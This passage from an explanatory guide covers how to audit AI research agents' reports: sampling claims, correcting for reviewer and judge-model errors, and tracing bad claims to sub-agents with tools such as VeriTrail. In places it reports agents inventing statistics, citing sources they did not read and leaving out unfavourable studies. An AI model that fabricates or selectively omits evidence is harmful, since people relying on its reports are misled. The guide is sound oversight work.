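The 95% doesn't mean that a report with a clean sample has a 95% chance of being good. It means that a report with 15 or more bad claims would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. To get the probability that the report is reliable, the reviewer also needs a starting estimate. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use Bayes' rule:

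probability of no bad claims after a clean sample = *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*)

Here *r* is the probability, before any checking, that the report has no bad claims, and *q* is the probability that a report with bad claims produces a clean sample. Suppose the department thinks its report is equally likely to have no bad claims or exactly two. A report with two would pass a check of 54 claims 67% of the time, so a clean sample raises the probability of no bad claims only from 50% to 60%. Raising it to 80% would take a clean sample of 150 claims.

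The number of checks needed here grows with the length of the report, unlike the number needed to rule out a 5% error rate. In an example by Bańka and Chudziak, also with two bad claims, reaching 80% takes 5 checks in a text of 10 claims and 40 in a text of 80. They confirmed the formula on artificial texts assembled from labelled claims, using a checker that never made mistakes, so their test supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the method works on real reports.

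### Reviewers who miss errors

If a reviewer catches only a share *s* of the bad claims she examines, each draw exposes an error with probability *s* × *p*, and the condition becomes

(1 − *s* × *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

If a checker catches 60% of errors, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 99 clean claims instead of 59. For the 300-claim report, it takes 90 instead of 54, and checking those 90 takes 30 hours. A 60% catch rate is realistic, since the unaided specialists in DeepFact caught between 53% and 72% of the altered claims.

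Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used the same calculation to find how many agent transcripts a reviewer must check without finding a given flaw to show that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts have it. The number is 59 for a perfect reviewer, about 75 for people who catch 80% of flaws and about 120 for a judge model that catches half. They assumed no false alarms, because a person would confirm each suspected flaw before it counted. The department could likewise have a second reviewer check every claim that the first one rejects.

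A reviewer can have a high average catch rate and still miss every error of a certain kind. If she only compares numbers, she will accept every claim like the Lindhaven sentence, where the 24% is in the source but the comparison streets are missing. Even if she found no errors in a thousand claims, the department would learn nothing about errors of that kind. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to detect a misstatement.

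### Correcting an observed error rate

Most samples from a long report will contain some bad claims, so the reviewer has to estimate a rate. The usual sample-size formula appears in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026), a plan for auditing an AI system's decisions about Indonesian cultural records:

*n* ≥ *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *ε*²

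Here *ε* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within five percentage points requires checking 139 claims from a very large report, or about 95 from a report with 300 claims.

This margin covers only the chance variation in which claims were sampled. The reviewer's mistakes also distort the rate, as a judge model's errors distort citation scores, and a larger sample doesn't remove that distortion.

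If the department knows her catch rate and false-positive rate, it can work backwards from what she flagged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form:

true error rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor catches 60% of bad claims, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and flags 16 of 100 claims sampled from a 300-claim report. The estimated share of bad claims is (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 20%, or 60 claims in the whole report. The formula goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and has long been used for medical screening tests, which also miss cases and raise false alarms.

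To measure the reviewer's catch rate and false-positive rate, the department could hide 40 claims it has altered and 40 it knows are sound among the rest. If she flags 24 of the altered claims and two of the sound ones, the rates are 60% and 5%. These 80 extra checks would take about 27 hours, but the department could reuse the rates for later reports if her accuracy stayed the same.

The 20% estimate is still very uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95% interval that allows for chance in both the sample and the known-answer claims, and in this example it runs from about 0% to 38%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample and the sound known-answer claims. The sound claims matter more than the altered ones here because a small error in the false-positive rate applies to the roughly 80% of the report that is sound.

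Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the best split of the 80 claims would be about 50 sound and 30 altered, though this would narrow the interval only slightly. DeepFact's 23 sound and 120 altered claims were much better suited to measuring how many errors specialists catch than how many false alarms they raise.

The correction also depends on planted errors being about as hard to catch as natural ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones, the same 16 flags imply a true rate of 31%. Nobody knows how closely the two kinds match, so a mismatch may be a bigger problem than the width of the interval.

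*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on real data. A judge model decided whether two comments on the same scientific paper made a similar point, for 65,704 pairs. In a test set with known answers, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The test set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so correcting the results for those pairs required assuming that the judge's error rates were the same.

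With too few known answers, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the team had only three labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains why weak judges make this worse. As a judge's catch rate approaches its false-positive rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so tiny changes in the data cause large changes in the result.

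Correction can't help when a judge flags no defects, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the catch rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model reported no defects in the work of transaction agents, while people confirmed 23.

### Giving important and doubtful claims more attention

A simple random sample is as likely to include a population figure in an appendix as the claim on which the department's decision rests. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) tells financial auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to sample only from the rest.

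Suppose a report contains 300 claims, 40 of them in its summary and recommendations. The reviewer checks all 40 and finds eight bad ones, then samples 50 of the other 260 and finds three. That is 6% of the sample, which projects to about 16 bad claims among the 260. Adding the eight gives about 24 bad claims, or 8% of the report. If she had divided the 11 bad claims she found by the 90 she checked, she would have reported 12%.

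This is a form of stratified sampling, in which the reviewer divides the claims into groups and samples each one separately. It makes the estimate more precise if the claims within each group are alike. FRC adds that results from one group apply only to that group, so the reviewer must project each group's results separately before adding up the projections.

Auditors can also draw individual pounds instead of invoices, which makes a £10,000 invoice a thousand times as likely to be selected as a £10 one. A research report has no unit like the pound, so the department would have to assign points to claims. If it gave 10 points to each of 20 crucial claims and one point to each of the other 280, a randomly drawn point would fall on a crucial claim 42% of the time, although only 7% of the claims are crucial. The result would estimate the share of claims that are bad, weighted by importance.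 This estimate would be only as good as the points, which the department should set before anyone checks a claim.

DeepFact's procedure for choosing claims is the nearest equivalent for deep research reports. Huang and colleagues combined a claim's importance with the risk that it was wrong:

1. They rated each claim's importance from 5, for a claim without which the report's argument collapses, down to 1, for irrelevant text.
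2. They set a quota for each level. Their example quotas are 40%, 35%, 20%, 5% and 0%, which for a batch of 40 claims means 16, 14, 8, 2 and none.
3. An automatic checker labelled every claim, and those it doubted got a higher weight.
4. Within each level, they drew claims at random in proportion to the weights. If a level had too few claims, the others took over the rest of its quota.

For example, suppose a level has 40 claims, the checker doubts 10 of them, and each doubtful claim has three times the weight of each other claim. The first draw then has a 50% chance of picking a doubtful claim, compared with 25% in a simple random sample.

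Such a sample finds more errors per hour, but its raw error rate will usually overstate the rate for the whole report. The reviewer can correct for this by weighting each checked claim by the number of claims it represents. Mohl and colleagues did this with transcripts. For each benchmark, they aimed to check 25 transcripts that their judge model had flagged and 25 that it had not, then weighted each checked transcript by the size of its group divided by the number checked in that group.

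Applied to the department's report, this might look as follows:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Checked | Bad among those checked | Each stands for | Estimated bad claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 25 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Accepted | 250 | 25 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 300 | 50 | 17 | – | 50 |

The raw rate is 34%, but the weighted rate is 17%. One more bad claim among the 25 accepted ones would raise the weighted rate to 20%, so the reviewer should check enough of the claims that the judge accepted. Lawyers run a similar check, called an elusion test, when software sorts millions of documents for a lawsuit. They draw a random sample from the documents the software set aside as irrelevant and count how many are relevant.

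Weighting can't correct for claims that had no chance of being selected. A DeepFact sample with a 0% quota for the lowest level provides no information about claims at that level.

How much to check depends on how much time a missed error would waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts of company figures. Looking up all nine lines in a draft took 27 minutes, and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking everything saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600 = 0.045). For the department, if a claim has a 10% chance of being bad, a 20-minute check that catches 60% of errors is worthwhile when the error would waste more than about five and a half hours. A wrong number behind a new speed limit would easily waste that much, but a wrong date in a footnote probably wouldn't.

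In the same experiment, the AI reviewer's suspicions helped but were far from enough to find the faulty line reliably. When it could look up only one line, it found the faulty one 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

### Errors that share a sub-agent

Errors in the example report come in groups, because one sub-agent's note can supply ten sentences. Whether this undermines the sample depends on the question the sample is meant to answer.

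*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) distinguishes questions about a fixed set of items from questions about the process that produced them. If the department wants to know how many of these 300 claims are bad, the claims are fixed and only the selection of claims to check is random. The figure of 54 then holds even if the errors cluster, provided the reviewer draws individual claims at random.

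Three hundred claims from one run are much weaker evidence about the pipeline's reliability than one claim from each of 300 runs, because they may all reflect one lucky or unlucky search. This clustering is why Huang and colleagues treated each report as a single unit when they calculated the uncertainty of their results, and why *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers instead of individual comments.

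Clustering also matters if the reviewer checks all the claims from one sub-agent instead of claims from across the report. This is quicker because many of the sub-agent's claims cite the same pages, but if those claims tend to be right or wrong together, checking 50 of them may reveal little more than checking one.

Even a random sample can miss all of a small sub-agent's claims. Suppose one sub-agent supplied 12 of the 300 claims and got all of them wrong because it read an outdated edition of the casualty statistics. A random sample of 54 has about a 9% chance of including none of the 12. The reviewer can avoid this by grouping the claims by sub-agent and randomly drawing at least a few from each group. She needs the log to tell which sub-agent supplied which claim. If she has only the report, she can group claims by section or cited source as a rougher substitute.

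When several errors share a feature, FRC suggests that auditors identify every item with that feature and check those too. In the example, one error from the outdated edition would lead the reviewer to the other 11. She should correct them all but leave the extra checks out of her estimated error rate, because she didn't choose those claims at random.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

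A judge model can label all 300 claims cheaply, but its labels are biased. A reviewer's labels are better, but she can afford only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by using the reviewer's labels to measure how far off the judge is on average:

estimated error rate = judge's rate on all claims + average of (reviewer's label − judge's label) on the checked claims

A label is 1 for a bad claim and 0 for a sound one. Suppose the judge flags 54 of the 300 claims, or 18%. The reviewer then checks 50 random claims without seeing the judge's verdicts:

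| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Reviewer finds sound | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 11 | 39 | 50 |

The judge flagged 11 of these claims, and the reviewer found 10 bad, so the correction is (10 − 11) ÷ 50, or −2 percentage points. The estimate is 16%, or 48 bad claims. The reviewer's sample alone would have given 20%. The combined estimate is lower partly because the sample happened to contain a larger share of claims the judge flagged than the report as a whole.

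The main benefit is a smaller margin of error, about 6 percentage points compared with about 10 for the reviewer's labels alone. Without the judge, she would have had to check about 105 claims to get the same margin, which would have taken another 18 hours.

The margin depends on how often the judge and the reviewer disagree. In this example, they disagreed on three of the 50 claims. If they had disagreed on about eight, the judge's labels would not have made the basic estimate any more precise. DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 17% of claims, or roughly eight in 50, so a judge of that quality would have contributed little. PPI++, a refinement of the method, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. *Power Analysis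 for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs.

Mozer shows that the method's basic formula is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976. She also warns against using a single correction to compare groups. If the judge is too harsh on one sub-agent's statistics and too lenient on another's summaries, the average correction leaves both biases in place, however many claims the reviewer checks. To compare sub-agents, the department would need a separate correction for each.

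Prediction-powered inference treats the reviewer's labels as the truth, so the 16% estimates the share of claims she would have flagged if she had checked all 300. If she catches 60% of bad claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the Rogan–Gladen formula raises the estimated share of bad claims to 20%.

The two methods need different labels. Prediction-powered inference requires labels on a random sample of the report's own claims, so planted claims won't work. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use planted claims. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even when the test set and the material under review have different proportions of good and bad items, as long as the judge's catch rate and false-positive rate are the same on both.

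Reviewers should work without seeing anyone else's verdict or reasoning. In an earlier check for *PaperAnchor*, the auditing models could read the writing agent's instructions for calculating each number. A second audit without those instructions disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors the first had reported. A model judge can also perform poorly. Of 13 errors in the study that a person confirmed, a program that recalculated the numbers had caught 11, and an audit agent running on Claude Sonnet had caught two.

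### One serious error, and what the report leaves out

If just one of the 300 claims is dangerously wrong, a random sample of 54 has an 18% chance of including it. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have about an 11% chance of finding it in that sample, and a 60% chance if they checked every claim. The department is better off deciding which errors would do the most damage and having two people check every claim where one could occur. If the two missed errors independently, they would catch 84% between them, but they would probably miss some of the same errors.

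Sampling claims from the report can't reveal what the agents left out, however large the sample. Financial auditors have the same problem with unpaid bills that a company never recorded. The PCAOB notes that sampling recorded items won't uncover these bills, so the auditor must sample from a source that would include them. For instance, an auditor can sample later payments and check whether the company had recorded the debts they paid off.

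The department could borrow this idea by having the reviewer draw sources at random and look for them in the report, rather than start from claims and look for their sources. If the log lists the search results, she could sample from those and check whether the report treats each relevant study fairly. In the earlier example, the agents found seven evaluations of lower speed limits and cited only the five favourable ones. With this method, each of the two missing evaluations would have the same chance of selection as the others.

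Search results don't include studies that the agents never found, so to check for those the reviewer needs an independently compiled list, such as the bibliography of a published review. The log may also have gaps. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 used a sample of 100 messages to test whether their log was complete.

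## Tracing a claim back through the agents to its sources

If a reviewer traces a bad claim in her sample to a sub-agent's note, she can check every other sentence that relies on that note, and the developer can fix the step that failed. She can correct the claim itself without tracing it. Programs can do much of this tracing. In a small test from 2026, a program's diagnosis of a sentence matched the human diagnosis about three quarters of the time. There is much less evidence on how much reviewer time this saves.

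### What PROV records

Tracing requires a record of which text went into which step. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general format for such records called PROV. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a web page or a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is responsible for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or any piece of software.

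In the Lindhaven example, the newspaper article is an entity. The sub-agent was responsible for the note-taking, an activity that used the article and produced the note. Another activity used the note and produced the draft. A program can follow these links backwards to list every text that could have influenced the final report, and the town's evaluation would not be on the list.

PROV links show that one text came from another, but a sentence can contradict the source it came from. The links would look the same whether the sub-agent had summarised the article perfectly or invented a number. Rasheed and colleagues therefore consider PROV a foundation for auditing claims but not enough on its own.

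A developer could label a passage as support for a particular claim. Yin and colleagues object that each laboratory would store this label differently, for example in a file name or a database row, so a reviewer could not run the same query on two laboratories' logs.

### Records organised around claims

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a graph that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each supporting link has a strength between 0 and 1. They define four measures:

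provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between sources

audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the cited sources

A short answer that makes three claims from four sources illustrates the first three measures: coverage, soundness and contradiction transparency. A system that goes straight from sources to claims scores 0.33 on coverage, 0 on contradiction transparency and 0.25 on soundness, because only one of its four citations passes the threshold of 0.5. A system that records its reasoning scores 1 on all three. The example explains the measures well, but the contrast is too neat to show what real systems would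 score.

Some of the measures would also be hard to calculate for a long report. Soundness depends on a model's estimate of how strongly each source supports a claim, so the model's errors affect the score. To calculate contradiction transparency, somebody has to find all the conflicts between sources, including those missing from the report, and 100 sources form 4,950 pairs to check.

Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as a quick substitute for timing experts. This count can underestimate the reviewer's work. The Lindhaven claim has a short path, but the reviewer still has to read several paragraphs of the article to find the 15%.

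In August 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed treating the artefact as the unit of audit. An artefact can be a draft, a table, a version of the code or a single claim. Each one gets an identifier, and the log records every operation that turns one artefact into another. A claim's record lists its evidence and can also include the value the agent took from that evidence and what the agent compared it with.

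In the proposal's main example, an agent's draft includes the claim that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, although the experiment found a smaller improvement or none. In an ordinary log, the claim is somewhere in a model's output, and the evidence may be a file path in a tool's output. Under the proposal, a checking program labels the claim "unsupported" and attaches both the claimed value and the value from the experiment. The reviewer can then request all unsupported claims in the final draft without reading thousands of log entries.

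Yin and colleagues also want logs to keep rejected results and human interventions. In the speed-limit report, such a log could show that the agents found and discarded two unfavourable evaluations. Corrections add new records without replacing the old ones.

Both papers argue for a design and support it with worked examples, not experiments on reviewers. A writing agent might fill in the evidence for a claim after writing it, and the record would then show a plausible source instead of the one the agent used. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a claim's record does not guarantee that the claim is true.

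### VeriTrail, step by step

A method from Microsoft Research can trace claims through logs that have no special claim records. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, represent a finished run as a graph. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow runs from each input to the text that a model produced from it. One path through the transport department's graph might look like this:

| Stage | Text |
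|---|---|
| 1. Source | The newspaper article, with falls of 24% on streets with the new limit and 15% on comparable streets |
| 2. Note | "Lindhaven evaluation (2021): pedestrian injuries down 24% under 30 km/h limit." |
| 3. Summary | "Pedestrian injuries in Lindhaven fell 24% under the 30 km/h limit." |
| 4. Report | "Lowering the limit to 30 km/h cut pedestrian injuries in Lindhaven by about a quarter." |

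VeriTrail starts at the report and works towards the source:

1. **Extract the claim.** A model splits the report into claims that make sense on their own, then breaks each claim into parts. Here the parts are that injuries fell by about a quarter and that the lower limit caused the fall.
2. **Select evidence.** A program numbers the sentences in all the summaries that fed into the report. A model picks the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation.
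3. **Give a verdict.** A model labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". Suppose it decides that the Lindhaven summary fully supports the claim.
4. **Go back.** VeriTrail moves to the notes behind that summary and repeats steps 2 and 3. The Lindhaven note also seems to support the claim, so VeriTrail moves on to the article. At this point the model sees the full text of the source. It should notice the 15% and decide that the claim is not fully supported.
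5. **Name the stage.** VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim had full support and names the stage that supplied the evidence. Here that is stage 2, the note.

The user chooses how many negative verdicts in a row end VeriTrail's search. After each earlier negative verdict, VeriTrail widens the search to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it missed some evidence.

The stage VeriTrail identifies depends on how strict the model is. A stricter model might judge in the first round that a fall "under" the limit was not necessarily caused by it. If it reached the same verdict in later rounds, VeriTrail would place the error in the report instead of the note. Both answers are reasonable, but each leaves out one of the two mistakes. The note omitted the comparison streets, and the writing agent added the causal claim.

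Microsoft's web page on its VeriTrail method gives a real example of a claim that became stronger in the last step. The final answer included the claim that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. In the closest sentence from one step earlier, battery disposal and repair "may also contribute" to slow sales, with no mention of China. VeriTrail found no full support for the claim in that step or the one before it, and traced the error to the final answer.

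VeriTrail tests whether a claim is faithful to what the agents read, so the claim would pass if the report had described the newspaper article correctly but cited the evaluation. The method also needs every intermediate text. A customer of OpenAI's multi-agent beta couldn't build the whole graph, because the service encrypts the messages between agents.

### How often VeriTrail is right

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets that preserve all the intermediate texts. One contains 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. A model produced these by summarising passages and then summarising the summaries. The other contains 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG produced the answers by extracting people, organisations and relationships from the articles and writing several layers of summaries about them. Its graphs have about 114,000 nodes per question.

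People judged whether the sources supported each claim, except for the 48% of book claims that repeated information an earlier study had already found faithful. About 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims were not fully supported. The table compares VeriTrail, running on GPT-4o, with other methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a method accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it flags.

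| Method | Balanced accuracy, books | Balanced accuracy, news | Unsupported news claims flagged | Supported news claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative verdict | 85% | 83% | 90% | 24% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 84% | 76% | 56% | 3% |
| Search for similar passages, then GPT-4o | 77% | 74% | 58% | 10% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small checking model | 69% | 69% | 43% | 5% |
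| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole source | 61% | 58% | 70% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with as much of the source as fits | 58% | 62% | 29% | 6% |

The table shows the best of several settings for the search method and the small checking model, so the comparison is fair to them. But all these models are now old, and a current model given a whole book would probably do much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. That could shrink VeriTrail's lead in detecting errors, though the current model would still not provide a path through the intermediate texts.

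Tracing accounts for only part of VeriTrail's lead. Metropolitansky and Larson also tested a version that kept the tracing but replaced the model that selects evidence with a simple similarity search. On the news articles, this version still did better than searching the sources directly, but its results on the books were mixed. The researchers credit most of VeriTrail's advantage on the books to its careful selection of evidence.

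Some of the method's mistakes resemble those of human readers. It accepted a claim that "NATO and its member states" had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the evidence mentioned only member states. It also rejected a correct claim about Nike's sales in North America, because it selected the right sentence but not the heading several lines above that named the region. A human reviewer who saw only the selected sentence would not have known the region either.

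The human labels are also imperfect. Agreement between annotators on the news claims was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 on the claims that no annotator reported being unsure about.

More importantly for tracing, the labels record whether each claim is supported but not the stage at which each error entered. The scores therefore measure how well VeriTrail detects unsupported claims, not how often it identifies the right stage.

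### Which agent made the mistake

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, describes a method that people have checked for this purpose. It compares each agent's output with that agent's inputs. If an agent accurately repeats another agent's mistake, it passes, and the search moves to the other agent.

For each sentence, a judge model looks for passages in the agent's input that support it. If they don't fully support it, the agent has made something up. If they do, the method checks whether the agent relied on material that had no citation, left out citations altogether, or cited only some of the sources it needed. If it finds no mistake, it moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and continues until it finds a mistake or reaches a source document. It uses the copies of web pages saved in the log, so later changes to a page don't affect the result.

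To test the method, the team took 50 sentences from reports by AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. Two graduate students independently labelled each sentence as one of the four kinds of mistake, no mistake, or no citation needed. They could see everything the writing agent had received. A third student settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

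The method matched the final human label for 76% of the 50 sentences. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 86%. The method also found the same supporting passages as the students for 75% of the relevant sentences, which matters because these passages determine where it looks next.

The team argues that testing one step is enough to validate the whole trace, since the method only repeats that step. But mistakes can build up over several steps, as they do in the pipeline. If the method chose the right passages 75% of the time at each step, independently, it would follow three steps correctly only 42% of the time. This matters less for errors the method finds in the last agent's work, which it reaches in one step.

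The team then applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. It measured how often each agent made a mistake in a sample of its sentences, and separately traced the errors in the final reports:

| System and agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: orchestrator, which writes the report | 31% | 85% |
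| AI-Q: planner | 22% | 0% |
| AI-Q: researcher | 71% | 15% |
| AI-Q: searcher's summaries | 62% | under 1% |
| MS-Agent: orchestrator, which edits the report | 17% | 53% |
| MS-Agent: reporter, which drafts it | 62% | 47% |
| MS-Agent: researcher | 47% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: searcher's summaries | 1% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: orchestrator | 93% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit: researcher | 50% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: searcher's summaries | 15% | 0% |

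In AI-Q, the researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator but accounts for far fewer of the errors in the final report. Much of what the researcher writes may never reach the report. The method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a finding and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method records only the dropped citation. The orchestrator's 85% is therefore the share of errors for which it made the last mistake, and the researcher may have contributed to some of them.

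A further experiment fits this explanation. The team told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the orchestrator's share of errors fell from 85% to 77% while the researcher's rose from 15% to 23%. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, but each of these percentages has a standard error of three to four points, so the improvement could be partly chance.

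The kind of mistake differed between systems. Inventions made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 11% of those in MS-Agent's, and nearly all the rest were citation mistakes. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the agents' internal notes by identifiers that are useless to an outside reader. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were inventions. It often attached a precise but made-up statistic to a real source.

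The agents that summarised one document at a time were the most reliable. AI-Q's searcher, which summarises several documents together, made a mistake in 62% of its sentences, compared with 1% and 15% for the single-document summaries in the other two systems. The systems run on different models, which may explain some of the difference, but a reviewer with little time should probably look first at the steps that combine documents.

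On the Lindhaven sentence, the method would detect that the note cites the evaluation although the sub-agent had read only the article. It might well miss the more serious fault, which is the missing comparison. The article contains everything in the note about injuries, so the note would pass a check that its inputs support it. If the judge also accepted the writer's rewording, the method would not trace the omission to any agent. VeriTrail is more likely to catch this fault because it compares the report's own claim with the article.

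### How the blame rule affects the result

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where errors start. Barrak gave 673 multiple-choice questions to pipelines in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the problem after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. He tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

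Since every question has a known answer, a program can find the step where a correct answer becomes wrong. It assigns the error to the critic if the critic made the executor's correct answer wrong, and to the executor if the executor made the planner's correct answer wrong and the critic didn't fix it. It assigns all other errors to the planner.

Planners introduced errors in anywhere from 1% of cases (Gemini on programming questions) to 40% (GPT-4o on exam questions). The later agents changed fairly little. They repaired errors at rates of 1% to 10%, depending on the model and role, and spoiled correct answers at rates below 2%. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the best predictor of failure.

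Barrak's rule contributes to that conclusion. A question too hard for all three agents counts against the planner because the planner answers first. If two agents introduce errors into the same claim, Barrak's rule will usually assign the error to the earlier one, while the method in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* assigns it to the later one. A developer who wants to know which agent to improve should therefore count all the mistakes along the path, not just the one a rule selects.

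Barrak's task is also much easier than tracing a research report because its answers are known. He acknowledges that real deployments would need a substitute for known answers, such as a verifying agent or software tests. His traceable pipelines, which keep structured records, cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines, and the typical response time rose from about 2 seconds to 20 to 25 seconds in the heavier configurations.

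### Finding the author when the log is missing

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each agent's writing in advance, for cases where a reviewer has only the finished text. Every agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probability of each word it might write next. The change is too small for a reader to notice, but it leaves a statistical pattern over a long enough passage. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of text against them, looks for points where the best match changes, and assigns each segment to an agent.

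In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that had to guess from the text alone got less than a third right. Older watermarking methods, adapted for these tests, scored 74% to 84%, so the gain over them was modest.

Marking each agent's text would help more with a transcript of several agents talking than with a deep research report, because heavy rewriting weakens the marks and a writing agent heavily rewrites the other agents' notes. The department's whole report would probably carry the writing agent's mark, including the sentence whose error began in the sub-agent's note. The method also requires every agent's operator to cooperate before anything has gone wrong.

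Nian and colleagues also tested whether the marks help with Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. It contains records of failed multi-agent runs in which people identified the agent responsible and the step that decided the failure. A model then has to find both. The team compared three ways of presenting the record to the model:

| How the model reads the record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
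| All at once | 54% | 13% |
| One step at a time | 35% | 26% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 44% | 24% |

Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent and worst for finding the step. Even the best method for finding the step was wrong about three quarters of the time, so a reviewer who started at the step it suggested would usually have to keep looking. These methods date from 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

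When the team removed the agents' names from the records, the figure fell from 54% to 4%. The hidden marks brought it back up to 24%, so a log that keeps the names is clearly better.

Who&When looks for a single decisive mistake, which suits a task that either succeeds or fails. TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, tests how well models find and classify the errors in an agent's record. That is closer to what the transport department needs, because its report could contain 42 bad claims with different origins.

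### How much work tracing saves

Neither Metropolitansky and Larson nor *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares reviewers' times with and without a trace, but both papers allow rough estimates.

The students who labelled AI-Q's sentences took about 10 minutes to check each one, and that covered only one agent's work. At that rate, tracing a claim through three agents by hand would take half an hour. Tracing all the claims in a 300-claim report would take 150 hours, which is longer than the 100 hours assumed earlier for checking them all against their sources.

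The annotators of the news claims were much faster. Metropolitansky and Larson paid four people $15 to $20 an hour, $1,350 in total, to label 560 claims each, which works out at roughly two minutes per label. These annotators had only nine or ten articles to search for each claim, and they skimmed them once for a whole group of claims. Most of the time saved would probably come from narrowing the search this way. Irons and colleagues' experiment with matching paragraphs also suggests this.

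A tracing program can also reduce the number of claims a person has to check. Suppose that VeriTrail performed as well on the department's report as on the news articles, and that 42 of the 300 claims were bad. If the reviewer spent 20 minutes on each flagged claim and judged it correctly, the results would be:

| | Claims flagged | Bad claims found | Bad claims missed | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
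| No tracing, check everything | – | 42 | 0 | 100 hours |
| Stop after one negative verdict | 99 | 38 | 4 | 33 hours |
| Stop after three in a row | 32 | 23 | 19 | 11 hours |

The stricter setting, which stops after one negative verdict, cuts the time by two thirds and misses few errors. At the prices in the paper, running it would cost about $366 on GPT-4o and about $42 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out inconclusive verdicts, which affected 8% of the news claims. Research reports may also be harder to check than answers about news articles, and VeriTrail can't flag a claim that accurately repeats an error in its source.

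The reviewer could also read the trace. On the news articles, VeriTrail examined at most about 1% of the nodes for each claim. That is still up to about 1,100 texts, but it returns only the sentences it selected and short summaries of them. If these let her judge a claim in five minutes instead of 20, the 99 flagged claims would take about eight hours. The selected sentences and summaries could also mislead her, as in the Nike example, so she would sometimes have to open the source.

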